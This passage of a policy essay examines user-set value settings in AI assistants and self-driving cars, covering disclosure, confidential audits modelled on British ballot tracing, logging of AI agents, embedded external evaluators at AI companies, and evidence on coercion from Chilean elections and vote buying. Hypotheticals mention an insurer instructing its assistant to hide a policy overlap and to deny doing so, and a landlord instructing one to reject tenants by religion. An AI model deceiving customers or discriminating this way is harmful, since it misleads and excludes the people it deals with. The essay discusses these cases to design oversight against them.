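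In online surveys from the same period, most people wanted other people's cars to minimise deaths but preferred to ride in a car that protected its passengers. This resembles Mill's distinction between the preferences people state and the ones they act on. If a light on the roof showed each car's setting, some owners might choose a less selfish setting.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how a personal setting could work in a self-driving car. In the simplest version, the passenger turns a knob to altruistic, impartial or egoistic. In a finer version, the knob gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and a pedestrian's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies the passenger's weight by the chance that swerving will kill the passenger, and the pedestrian's weight by the chance that driving on will kill the pedestrian. It then chooses the action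 with the lower product.

| Weight on passenger | Risk to passenger if car swerves | Risk to pedestrian if it drives on | Result for swerving | Result for driving on | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Drives on |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.095 | 0.05 | Drives on |

In the last row, the car kills the pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and want each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be. If the knob allowed an illegal choice, they would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger, which was also Lin's view. They think passengers who choose selfish settings should at least pay higher insurance premiums.

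The insurer would need to know the setting to set the premium, and a court might need to know it after a crash. None of these remedies requires pedestrians to know it, and they could do little with the information because they can't check every approaching car.

But watching how the car drives wouldn't protect her either. Cars set to 0.5 and 0.6 behave identically on ordinary trips and in many emergencies. They behave differently only when the risks fall within a narrow range, as in the first two rows of the table. Anyone who wants to stop dangerous settings before they kill someone therefore has to limit or inspect the settings directly.

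The dispute produced no agreed rule. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings. Germany passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021, but *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to its "(non-)regulation" of such dilemmas.

AI providers could also limit settings, for instance by refusing an instruction to reject tenants of a certain religion. But a limit is easier to write for a setting that is a single number than for a phrase such as "people who share our way of life".

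### How much to disclose

Opponents of disclosure can argue that a counterparty needs to know what an agent does and which person or firm it acts for, but not what that person or firm values. A house buyer needs to know that the estate agent works for the seller and is telling the truth about the roof, but not whether the seller cares more about money or about moving near her grandchildren.

This argument is persuasive when the counterparty can check what the agent does. It is less persuasive when the agent can do harm by leaving something out, such as not telling an insurance customer that an existing policy already covers most accidents. Even then, the customer may need to know only part of the employee's configuration, or none of it.

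The full text would reveal far more than the customer needs. The employee might have explained her ranking by mentioning a quarrel with her manager or her mother's bad experience with an insurer. The text could also mislead the customer. On a system like OpenAI's, the insurer's instructions outrank the employee's, so "put honesty before sales" might reassure the customer even though the insurer had told the assistant not to mention the overlap. A disclosure rule that covered users but not deployers would expose the employee without revealing the insurer's instruction, which takes priority over hers.

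A category such as "customer first", "balanced" or "sales first" would keep her private details out of the disclosure and let customers compare advisers. But categories can hide large differences. On the car's knob, "egoistic" could cover both a passenger at 0.51, who values her own life about as much as a stranger's, and one at 0.95, who values hers 19 times as much. Whoever defines the categories could also make them misleading. Vandamme admits that the person who writes the list of reasons on a ballot could use it to manipulate voters. An insurer could similarly define "customer first" so loosely that every adviser qualified.

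A notice that the user has changed the default settings would reveal even less and be nearly useless. Customers would not learn from it what the assistant does or whom it acts for. Suppose 60 of 100 advisers have changed their settings, 57 for harmless reasons and three to hide drawbacks from customers, and the other 40 are hiding nothing. The notice would raise the chance that an adviser is hiding drawbacks from 3 percent to 5 percent. It would also cast suspicion on 57 people who have done nothing wrong, including the employee who put honesty first.

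The assistant could instead answer questions about the settings when asked. Most customers would never ask, so this would expose fewer users. But Mill, like Castel, worried that a powerful person who asks will hold silence against anyone who declines to answer. Software could also ask far more questions than a person would. Ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 configurations, so a counterparty's assistant could reconstruct much of what the user wanted to keep private.

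Questions about conduct avoid most of these problems. The customer can ask whether the existing policy already covers accidents, whether the assistant has left out a cheaper option, and whether it acts for the insurer. The assistant can answer all three without mentioning the employee's values, so a manager who posed as a customer would learn little more than he could from reading her emails. But the customer would have to trust the answers, and an insurer that had told the assistant to hide the overlap might also have told it to deny doing so.

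## The case for confidential audit

The insurance customer can't tell whether an assistant's answers are honest, but someone who could read its instructions might be able to. Supporters of an audit rule can agree with Lever and Manin that managers, neighbours and rivals should not see a user's settings. They can still object to a rule that also hides the landlord's instruction to prefer "people who share our way of life". The auditor would have to keep what it reads confidential and could not punish anyone for an opinion.

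Suppose this body investigates a complaint about the insurer and reads that the employee puts honesty before sales and cares little about wealth. Neither value is an offence, so the body would have to leave both out of its report and not disclose them to her manager. An instruction to turn away tenants of a particular religion is different, because a landlord who acts on it breaks the law in many countries.

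### Auditing a system, a total or a person

An auditor can test whether an assistant works as its provider claims without seeing anyone's real settings. She can invent 100 insurance advisers who put honesty first and 100 who put sales first, then give all their assistants the same question from a customer whose policy already covers most accidents. If the assistants mention that coverage for 90 of the honesty-first advisers and 40 of the others, the setting has an effect. If they never mention it, something other than the users' settings is probably the cause, and the auditor should ask to see the insurer's instructions. She could also check whether the assistant follows some values less faithfully than others, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh found for users who put power, wealth or achievement first.

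In an election, the equivalent is checking the count. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example in *Manner of Voting at UK Elections* (2025), a research paper it wrote around 2014. Officials in Croydon had rejected 44 ballot papers because they lacked an official mark. In 1974 a court used the numbers on the papers to confirm that genuine polling stations had issued them. The court learned which station each paper came from and which candidate it was marked for, but not who had cast it.

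An audit of totals would count how many users have chosen each setting, much as officials publish election results. A regulator who learned that 380 of an insurer's 400 advisers put sales first might want to know how the insurer pays them. But totals can reveal one person's choice even when the advisers are divided. If the insurer reports that 250 of 400 advisers put honesty first in May and 249 of 399 did in June, and the only change is that one adviser left, her former colleagues can work out that she put honesty first. British officials reduce a similar risk by mixing the papers from each ballot box with those from another before counting them. An auditor could reduce this risk by rounding the figures and leaving out small teams.

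Totals drawn from conversations would be more intrusive than those drawn from settings. In *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, Joshi (2024) considered whether regulators could check that personal assistants expose their users to a range of views. She expected "massive privacy challenges", because people tell an assistant about their routines and intimate preferences even when they only want it to schedule appointments. She also thought it would be hard to hold the assistant responsible for a one-sided answer that the user had helped write.

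An auditor could not expose the landlord by using invented advisers or totals. The auditor would have to read the settings of one named person, the kind of audit that most alarms defenders of privacy. Britain has allowed a comparable check on individual votes since 1872.

### How Britain traces a vote

Every British ballot paper has a number on the back. When a clerk hands one to a voter, the clerk writes the voter's electoral register number beside the ballot paper's number on a separate list. Bromsgrove District Council's instructions for polling staff still include this step. Anyone with both the list and the ballot papers could work out how each person voted, so officials seal them in separate packets, which they normally keep for a year.

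A High Court or county court judge can order officials to open the packets, but only on sworn evidence that this is necessary to prosecute an offence involving ballot papers or to decide a challenge to an election. The special court that hears such challenges can also order this. The order can restrict who looks, when and where. Those who carry it out must take care not to reveal how anyone voted until someone has proved that the person voted and a court has declared the vote invalid.

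Tracing votes lets a court correct a result instead of cancelling it. Suppose a candidate wins by 12 votes and 20 people turn out to have voted under false names. Without tracing, the court can only uphold the result or order a new election. If it traces the 20 votes and finds that 17 went to the winner and three to the runner-up, it can subtract them and declare the runner-up elected by two votes.

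Court cases have rarely revealed how somebody voted. An early version of the Law Commission's list of cases contains seven that did, between 1886 and 2012. In one of them, in Exeter in 1911, a man admitted that he had voted twice. Courts have also avoided finding out how people voted when they could. After a candidate in North Lincolnshire won by one vote in 2003, an inspection found six faulty declarations of identity among the postal votes. That was enough to invalidate the election, so the court never matched the declarations to the ballot papers.

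The Law Commission found no evidence of unauthorised access to the papers. But in a 2012 case about postal voting fraud in Woking, the judge published how some people had voted, including some whose votes were genuine. These voters may have volunteered the information as witnesses.

One order, unrelated to fraud, came after officials lost the registers that recorded who had voted in the 2008 Glenrothes by-election. The House of Commons has its own power to open the packets after a parliamentary election, with no conditions on its use. It passed a motion, without debate, allowing the returning officer to reconstruct the registers from the sealed lists as long as he did not copy the ballot paper numbers.

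The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which observed Britain's 2005 election, recommended that the government consider abolishing ballot tracing and argued that ballots should stay secret even from judges. Ireland inherited the British system, but in 1972 its Supreme Court ruled by a bare majority that a secret ballot must be secret from everyone except the voter. Irish polling staff can now ask voters for identification, but if two people still vote under the same name, both votes count.

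A country that followed Ireland would have AI providers block forbidden instructions when users enter them, and would let nobody look for the ones that slipped through. Blocking would work much better on an explicit instruction like "reject Catholics" than on an indirect one like "people who share our way of life". Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed instructions do. An impostor's vote usually doesn't change the result of an election, but the landlord's instruction can deny a family a home.

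British tracing also depends on someone bringing a case, which takes money and a reason to be suspicious. A tenant may not have the money, and if an assistant turned them down with a plausible excuse, they may not suspect anything.

### What an auditor would have to find

A British court can trace a vote because clerks wrote down the numbers before anyone suspected fraud. An auditor would similarly need a record of the landlord's settings on the day he rejected the tenant, since he could delete the instruction as soon as he heard about the complaint.

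*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses three measures for tracking AI agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks with little supervision. An identifier would show people that they were dealing with an agent, and could link to information about it. Real-time monitoring would flag worrying behaviour as it happened. Activity logs would preserve some of the agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators could reconstruct an incident. The paper also considers how these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the law and economics of human agents, who often know more than the people they act for and may not be loyal to them. It makes visibility one of three principles for governing AI agents, along with inclusivity and liability.

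Both proposals are mainly about what agents do, rather than what their users value. But if an assistant adds the landlord's custom instruction to every request, a complete log of its inputs would include that instruction, along with his letters to his sister. A narrower log could record only the settings in force on each date.

Even the narrower log creates a problem for the insurance employee. If she could open it, her manager could ask her to, and the dated history would give him proof that a screenshot can't. A history kept for auditors would therefore probably have to be closed to users, as the number list is to British voters. In the EU this would need a legal exception, because the GDPR generally entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them.

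The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains something close to an audit rule for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives its reasons, and it must treat them as confidential. Software that filters job applications is high-risk, but an assistant that drafts emails about accident cover generally isn't. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems, so a hiring log might not include the manager's value settings. The Act originally applied these duties to hiring from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

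Courts can already obtain much more than this. In the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. That requirement ended in September 2025, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

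*When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that authorities in many countries may be able to obtain specific conversations for purposes ranging from criminal investigations to employer audits. A strict privacy rule would therefore have to take away powers that courts already have, whereas an audit rule would mostly have to narrow them.

### The auditors inside AI companies

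In the second half of 2026, AI companies began to let outside auditors work inside their offices. The reasoning in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) resembles the case for auditing settings. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. So it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

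METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has the deepest access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can make them remove information in narrow categories. These include customer data and details of how its models are built, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

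The first results show that confidentiality limits what the public can check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Similarly, if a tenant complained about a landlord's assistant and an auditor reported that the settings contained nothing unlawful, she would have to take the auditor's word for it.

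OpenAI previously relied on external tests of its models, which critics thought came too late and covered too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. The same is true of value settings. Tests with invented advisers can show how an assistant applies a setting, but not which of the provider's staff can read it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

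More auditors are due soon. In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with external auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

None of these auditors appears to have the job of reading users' value settings. They have described their work as assessing AI models' risks and the companies' safety practices. Anthropic lists customer data among the things it may redact, which suggests METR's staff might come across some, but that doesn't entitle them to search it. They also wouldn't be an obvious choice to investigate a landlord, because that requires knowledge of housing law and the legal power to open his settings.

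An auditor that did hold users' settings would also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in *Update on Security at METR*. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense, and in May, others tried to reach internal data through a part of its system exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses.

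### Keeping the auditor from becoming a coercer

An auditor who can read settings could use them the way Manin feared politicians would use a public record of votes. Officials who disliked an animal welfare campaign, for instance, could search its members' settings until they found something to charge them with. A promise of confidentiality would not protect the members, because the threat would come from the auditor. Alabama's demand for the NAACP's membership lists shows this worry is realistic.

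The obvious safeguard is to require a warrant. As with British ballots, a judge would have to approve each search of a named person's settings, based on sworn evidence. This would rule out routine scans of everyone's settings, which would cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose 500 of 100,000 landlords have given their assistants discriminatory instructions, and a scan catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The scan would flag 450 guilty landlords and 995 innocent ones.

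British law also protects voters in a way that is hard to copy. A judge decides that a vote is invalid before learning whom it was for, and the choice itself never counts against the voter. In the landlord's case, the choice is the evidence, and the auditor has to read the rest of his instructions, and perhaps his chats, to tell whether "people who share our way of life" means people of his religion or people who go to bed early. British tracing is therefore a good precedent for who should authorise a search and how narrow it should be, but a poor one for judging the results.

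An audit could avoid punishing opinions by requiring proof that the instruction changed a decision. The auditor could run the landlord's assistant on the same applications with and without the instruction, repeating each run several times because a model's answers vary. If the instruction made no difference to the shortlists, it would count as an opinion and the auditor would have to drop the matter. This is easier than finding out whether prejudice influenced a human letting agent, but it would miss cases in which the landlord altered the shortlist himself.

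Limiting an audit to its stated purpose would stop an auditor looking for religious discrimination from passing on what she learned about the landlord's taxes or politics. The Glenrothes order did this by forbidding the returning officer to copy the numbers he didn't need. For value settings, one person could read the whole file and give the investigator only the lines about choosing tenants. Workplace assistants now allow employers access with no comparable limit built in, since the employer decides what to look for.

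Users should also be told when someone has looked at their records. The article on the OECD's site recommends that providers explain clearly who can obtain conversations and publish how often their own staff open them and how many outside requests they receive and grant. Such figures would show whether searches were rare, as they are with British ballots. But the landlord wouldn't learn from them that an auditor had opened his file, and he can't challenge a search he doesn't know about. Police often delay notice so that a suspect won't destroy evidence. An auditor who already had a sealed history of the landlord's settings would have less reason to delay.

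The same article suggests deleting conversations automatically, for example after three months. Deletion protects users from thieves and from a future government with less respect for privacy. But in England, a tenant generally has six months to bring a discrimination claim over housing, so deleting conversations after three months could destroy the evidence while she was still entitled to sue. A history of settings would have to be kept for at least as long as users can bring the claims it might support.

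The article also proposes giving AI conversations something like lawyer-client privilege. American law recognises no such general privilege, and in February 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to treat a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude as privileged. A broad privilege could also shield the landlord's instruction. A privilege that covered requests for personal advice, but not instructions about how to treat other people, would fit an audit rule better.

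These safeguards affect how freely people use their settings only if people know about them and trust them. Some British voters ask why the clerk is writing down their number, and in 2010 the official answer ran to more than 200 words. An Australian election official quoted by the Law Commission thought numbered ballots probably did more harm by making voters doubt that their vote was secret than by actually exposing votes. The insurance employee would need a much shorter answer, perhaps on the settings page, telling her that her employer cannot read her settings and that an auditor can read them only with a judge's permission.

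## Does visibility let employers and patrons dictate choices?

Hiding the insurance employee's settings from her employer protects her only if the employer would otherwise use them to control her. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI assistants, but economists and political scientists have tested it with votes. Some of their best evidence comes from rural Chile, where until 1958 landlords could find out how their workers voted.

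### Why a good job makes a worker easier to control

Even a badly paid worker can ignore a threat to sack him if he could earn as much elsewhere tomorrow. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) uses this point to explain how landlords control their workers' votes. A landlord cannot watch his workers all day, so he pays them well when the harvest is good and dismisses them when it is bad. This makes them work hard only if the job is better than their next-best option, by a margin economists call a rent. The landlord pays the rent to get hard work, but once he is paying it, he can also make the job depend on how the worker votes.

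Baland and Robinson (2011), in *The Political Value of Land*, reduce this to a simple rule. A worker who left the estate could sell his vote to the party he already liked, so he would gain both the price of the vote and the satisfaction of voting freely. He obeys the landlord if his rent, the amount he earns above what he could earn on his own, is at least as large as the two together. To take an invented example, suppose he earns 130 pesos on the estate and could earn 100 on his own, his vote would sell for 8, and voting freely is worth 10 to him. His rent of 30 exceeds 18, so he votes as the landlord wants, and the landlord can sell the vote to a party for 8 without paying him extra. If the estate paid only 105, the landlord would have to raise his pay by 13 to get a vote worth 8, and so would let him vote freely.

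This is why a party can buy votes more cheaply from landlords than from voters one by one.

The rule assumes that the landlord always finds out how the worker voted. If he only might find out, the worker gives in when

*q* × *L* > *v*

where *q* is the chance that the landlord finds out, *L* is what the worker loses if he does, and *v* is the value to the worker of choosing freely. A bonus works in the same way as a threat, with *L* as the money the worker would miss. The condition doesn't cover conformity.

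A secret ballot lowers *q* without changing the worker's loss, *L*, or his preferences. A law against dismissing people for their opinions lowers *L* if employers obey it, and a good supply of other jobs also lowers *L*. Baland and Robinson suggest that employers have less control over votes in towns because rents are probably smaller there, workers have better alternatives, and people are harder to monitor.

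### Chile before and after 1958

The Chilean workers were *inquilinos*, who lived on a landlord's estate under long-term and often hereditary arrangements. Most of their families thought they were better off there than outside, and workers who were dismissed would have to look for work as migrant labourers. Voters had to be literate, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, registered them and went with them to the polls. Each party printed its own ballot paper, and anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist one. Landlords often handed out the ballots of the party they preferred.

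On 31 May 1958 a new law replaced the party ballots with a single official ballot listing every party. During the debate a Socialist senator told the Conservatives that, without the old system, his party would have 18 senators instead of nine.

Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities to see what the law changed. They split the municipalities in half by the number of inquilinos per registered voter and looked at the vote for the two right-wing parties that landowners traditionally supported.

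| Municipalities | Right's share in 1957 | Right's share in 1965 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos | 32.1% | 15.9% | −16.2 |
| More inquilinos | 49.1% | 18.8% | −30.3 |
| Gap | 17.0 | 2.9 | −14.1 |

The right's vote fell almost twice as far where landlords had more workers to direct. Its decline alone would prove little, because the right lost votes everywhere as the Christian Democrats grew from a small party into the largest.

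A regression that allowed for lasting differences between municipalities gave a similar result. In 1957 the coefficient on inquilinos per voter was 0.438, which means that the right's vote share was about 6 percentage points higher in a municipality with 14 more inquilinos per 100 voters. By 1965 the coefficient had fallen by 0.435, to almost zero. In 1957 the right did slightly worse where there were more farm workers of other kinds, which suggests that its advantage came from the inquilinos' tie to the landlord and not from farm life in general.

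The result is less certain than the table suggests. No record shows how many inquilinos were registered to vote, so Baland and Robinson tried six sets of assumptions, and the effect was weaker under the two they found least plausible. It was also weaker when they let each province follow its own trend. In the 1961 election, three years after the reform, the change was smaller and not always statistically significant, which fits their expectation that landlords' influence would fade gradually. But peasants were part of the Christian Democrats' base, so some of the change by 1965 may have happened because inquilinos liked the new party, and not only because they no longer feared their landlords.

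If landlords profited from controlling their workers' votes, their land should have lost value when they lost that control. Baland and Robinson tested this with 1,117 newspaper advertisements for farms from August 1956 to December 1960. After the reform, the average inflation-adjusted asking price per hectare fell by 39 percent in provinces with an above-average share of inquilinos and by 20 percent in the others. After accounting for farm size and other trends, they estimated that control of votes had made up about 25 percent of the value of land. According to Bellemare's *Land and Politics*, the fall in the published version of the study was about 26 percent in areas where these ties between landlords and workers predominated.

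Landowners might instead have feared that a left-wing government would seize their estates. Baland and Robinson reply that a conservative won the presidency in 1958, that the stock market rose afterwards, and that the state could not expropriate a farm just for being large until 1967. But the left's candidate, Salvador Allende, had lost by only 33,416 votes, so buyers may have had some reason to worry.

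The estimate of 25 percent is also rather high. Baland and Robinson used the prices parties paid for votes in cities in 1915 to calculate that the votes of a large farm's inquilinos were worth 4 to 13 percent of the farm. The figure reaches 26 percent only if the landlord also controlled their wives' votes and those votes fetched the higher price. Baland and Robinson argue that the cash price of a vote leaves out other benefits, such as political office and influence over whether farm workers could form unions.

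### Did growing prosperity end vote buying?

Employers' hold over voters might have weakened even without the secret ballot, as workers became richer and found other jobs. Aidt and Jensen (2015) argue in *From Open to Secret Ballot* that this was already happening in the nineteenth century. The same bribe means less to a richer voter, so votes become more expensive. Towns offer anonymity and other employers, and schooling makes people less deferential. As buying votes became too expensive, politicians who had relied on it had less reason to defend open voting.

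In 14 countries, most of them in Western Europe, the chance of adopting the secret ballot in a given year was about 0.3 percent when income and the other measured factors were at average levels. The chance was 2.6 percent when income per person was one standard deviation higher. Among the American states, a similar increase in income per worker raised the chance only from 0.21 to 0.37 percent.

Aidt and Jensen used turnout to test whether vote buying was the link. People who can sell their votes have an extra reason to go to the polls, so turnout should fall when secrecy makes votes harder to sell, and fall less where vote buying has already declined. In American elections for governor between 1870 and 1950, turnout fell by about 5.6 percentage points after states introduced an official secret ballot, and by less where incomes were higher. For Britain, they compared turnout in 65 single-seat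 constituencies in the elections of 1868 and 1874, before and after the secret ballot. Turnout held up better in the more densely populated constituencies, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

Turnout is an indirect measure of vote buying, and other things can lower it. When Brazil introduced an official ballot in 1955, many people who couldn't read cast invalid votes, and some illiterate voters elsewhere may have stayed at home. Turnout is an even worse measure of threats, because a frightened worker may be more willing to vote once his employer can't see his choice. In Imperial Germany, turnout rose after the ballot became secret. The findings from America and Britain are therefore better evidence about bribery than about intimidation by employers.

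They also don't show that prosperity made secrecy unnecessary. Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016), in *An Introduction to Special Issue*, describe Christopher Kam's study of 500 British elections, based on complaints to Parliament about corruption. Kam found that the price of a bribe fell by half after Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, although rising incomes should have pushed it up. The fall makes sense if buyers would pay less for a vote they could no longer check.

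### When a candidate can see votes but can't punish voters

The condition predicts that showing people's choices to someone won't give that person control over them if they have nothing to lose. An experiment in Nairobi comes close to testing this. Guerra and Justesen (2022), in *Vote buying and redistribution*, recruited 288 people, mainly from Kibera, a large, poor settlement. They gave three quarters of them 100 tokens and the rest 800, and asked everyone to vote for one of two computer-simulated candidates.

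Candidate A promised to divide a common pool of tokens equally. Candidate B would spend part of the pool on the campaign and then divide the rest. In half the sessions, B's spending included offers of 25 tokens to most of the poorer participants for their votes. In half the sessions, participants also knew that the candidates could trace each person's vote.

Participants who received an offer from B did best to take the money and vote for A, because B could not punish them. Most voters chose A. Seeing the votes did not help B, who did worst when buying traceable votes. B won 22 percent of the vote in that case, compared with about 27 percent when buying votes under a secret ballot.

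The money still seems to have had some influence. When votes were traceable, 38 percent of those who accepted B's offer voted for B, compared with 11 percent of those who refused. But people who already liked B may have been more willing to accept. Guerra and Justesen also couldn't tell how those who took the money voted under a secret ballot, because they had kept those votes secret even from themselves.

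A law that stopped managers from punishing employees for their settings would make conditions in an office roughly like those in this laboratory, but only if it also covered penalties that are hard to recognise, such as being passed over for promotion.

### How patrons got round secrecy

Paper ballots and voting booths did not always hide people's choices. French ballots before 1913 often differed slightly in thickness, colour or size, so officials could work out how someone had voted and tell a local notable, who was often the voter's landlord or employer. In Imperial Germany, the official in charge of the polling station put each voter's ballot in the urn. Even when ballots looked alike, a small urn could keep them in the order they were cast, as Aidt and Jensen point out. Germany required envelopes and better booths in 1903 and standard urns in 1913. In Britain, voters who couldn't read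 still told a clerk their choice aloud after 1872, often in front of the parties' agents.

When votes were secret, patrons could still pay for behavior they could observe. British candidates after 1872 spent a larger share of their money on getting supporters to the polls and on free food and drink. In New York, parties paid their opponents' likely supporters to stay at home. American politicians also turned to other kinds of fraud. Teorell and colleagues report that, in complaints about elections to Congress, accusations of bribery and intimidation declined after the official ballot was introduced, while accusations of stuffing ballot boxes and padding the electoral roll increased.

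Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* explains that in a county with a few dozen voters, party workers can also use the totals to make a good guess at how people voted. They notice who comes to rallies and who accepts a lift to the polls. One party worker in Argentina said he knew how his neighbours had voted by whether they could look him in the eye. Some voters vote as agreed even if nobody checks, because they took the money and feel they owe something for it.

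A patron may not need to see people's choices if they think he can. In a 2003 survey, 37 percent of Argentine voters said that party workers could find out how someone had voted. In another survey, a quarter of American respondents believed that somebody was violating the secrecy of the vote. When a person decides whether to give in, *q* is her own estimate of the chance of discovery, even if it is wrong. Employers can already read some of what their staff tell an AI assistant, and an employee who doesn't know which parts may assume that her employer can read everything.

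Most of these tricks would work on value settings. An insurer could give its advisers a set of instructions to paste in, as landlords handed out ballots, and then watch who used it. If the assistant kept an anonymous, timestamped list of changes, a manager who knew who was at work could match changes to people, as officials could match ballots to voters when the urn was small. A rule that hid the settings themselves would not prevent either trick.

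### Employers and votes today

Employers still try to influence how their staff vote, although nearly all national elections now use secret ballots. For *Political Machines at Work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed employers and workers around the time of Russia's 2011 parliamentary elections. Just under a quarter of the employers had taken part in some form of political mobilisation. Firms vulnerable to state pressure were more likely to do so, which suggests that dependence can operate at two levels, with the government able to threaten a firm's income and the firm able to threaten its workers' jobs.

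In related work, the political scientists Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi estimate that employer mobilisation affects up to 25 percent of employed Russian voters. They argue that employers are probably better at delivering votes than party activists are. Their book, based on surveys in eight countries, finds the practice common and often coercive, according to Columbia University's *Celebrating Recent Work by Timothy Frye* (2025). Reuter and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez as evidence that it is common in the United States, so it isn't confined to poorer or less democratic countries.

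The surveys show that employers still try to influence workers' votes when they can't see the ballot, but the figures don't measure how many people voted against their wishes. A manager who reminds his staff to vote has mobilised them without threatening anyone, and a worker who hears his boss praise a candidate can still vote for someone else.

### From votes to value settings

Suppose the insurance employee earns $500 a month more than she would in her next-best job and expects to stay for another two years. Losing the job would cost her $12,000. Her manager wants her to put sales first, and she would give up $500 to keep honesty first. These figures and the chances in the table are invented.

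| What the manager can see | His threat | Her loss if he acts on it | Chance he finds out | Expected loss | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her settings | No bonus | $2,000 | 1 | $2,000 | Puts sales first |
| Only her emails | No bonus | $2,000 | 0.1 | $200 | Keeps honesty first |
| Only her emails | Dismissal | $12,000 | 0.1 | $1,200 | Puts sales first |
| Her settings | Dismissal, but she has an equally good offer | $0 | 1 | $0 | Keeps honesty first |

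Hiding her settings protects her bonus but not her job. She would be safe from a threat of dismissal only if the chance of discovery were below about 4 percent.

In the table, the manager never suspects an employee who has obeyed him. In practice he would make mistakes, because emails are poor evidence of settings. If he suspected 10 percent of the advisers who put honesty first and 6 percent of those who put sales first, switching to sales would lower the employee's risk of being suspected by only 4 percentage points. That reduction is worth $480 to her, slightly less than the $500 value she places on her setting, so she would keep it. His mistakes would give him less influence over her choice, but he would also sack some people who had done what he asked.

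An insurance office is in some ways a poor comparison with a Chilean estate. The landlord had to control the ballot to deliver the vote, but a manager who wants sales can pay a commission on accident cover without knowing anyone's settings. The insurer can also override an adviser's settings with its own instruction. Seeing her settings therefore adds less to the manager's power than seeing a ballot added to the landlord's. It would help him most if he wanted something he would rather not put in writing. A written instruction to hide the overlap between two policies leaves evidence for a regulator, whereas speaking privately to each adviser about her settings might not.

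Hiding the settings would probably change less than Chile's secret ballot did, because the manager would still have the emails and sales figures, while a landlord who couldn't see the ballot had few other clues to an individual vote. The employee is also less dependent on her manager than an inquilino was on the landlord, since she doesn't lose her home along with her job. But a worker whose right to stay in the country depends on her employer may have more to lose than an inquilino.

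The comparison with voting is closer for settings that have nothing to do with the job. Suppose the employee tells her own assistant at home to put time with her children above overtime, or to help her organise a union. Her manager can't order her to change this as part of her work, and he may not be able to infer it from sales figures or emails. But if he can see the setting, he can threaten her over it. Baland and Robinson similarly argue that, even with a secret ballot, an employer who pays more than the next-best job can control any political activity he can see, including demonstrations and union membership, by threatening to dismiss workers.

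People other than employers could also dictate a user's settings if they provide something the user needs and could withhold it. A father who pays his daughter's rent might ask to see whether her assistant follows the family's religion. She may have nowhere else to live as cheaply, and a law that covers only employers would not help her.

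## Do people express their real values when others can see?

A daughter might hide her values from her father because she doesn't want to disappoint him, even if he would never stop paying her rent. A law against threats would not prevent this kind of conformity. Keeping her settings private could help, but only if she conforms because he can see them, not because he has persuaded her.

Most of the evidence comes from politics and psychology laboratories. It suggests that having an audience makes people less likely to express values the audience opposes and more likely to express values it shares.

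### Donors whose neighbours could look them up

American presidential campaigns must report everyone who gives them more than $200. The Federal Election Commission publishes each donor's name, address, employer and chosen candidate on a website that anyone can search. Perez-Truglia and Cruces (2017), in *Partisan Interactions*, used this website for an experiment during the 2012 campaign. In May they sent letters to 91,998 recent donors, then tracked their gifts in the Commission's records until the end of the year.

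The researchers had to separate two effects that usually occur together. If a donor's neighbours can look up her gifts, she can usually look up theirs. She might then give less because they can see what she gives, or because she has learned how little they give.

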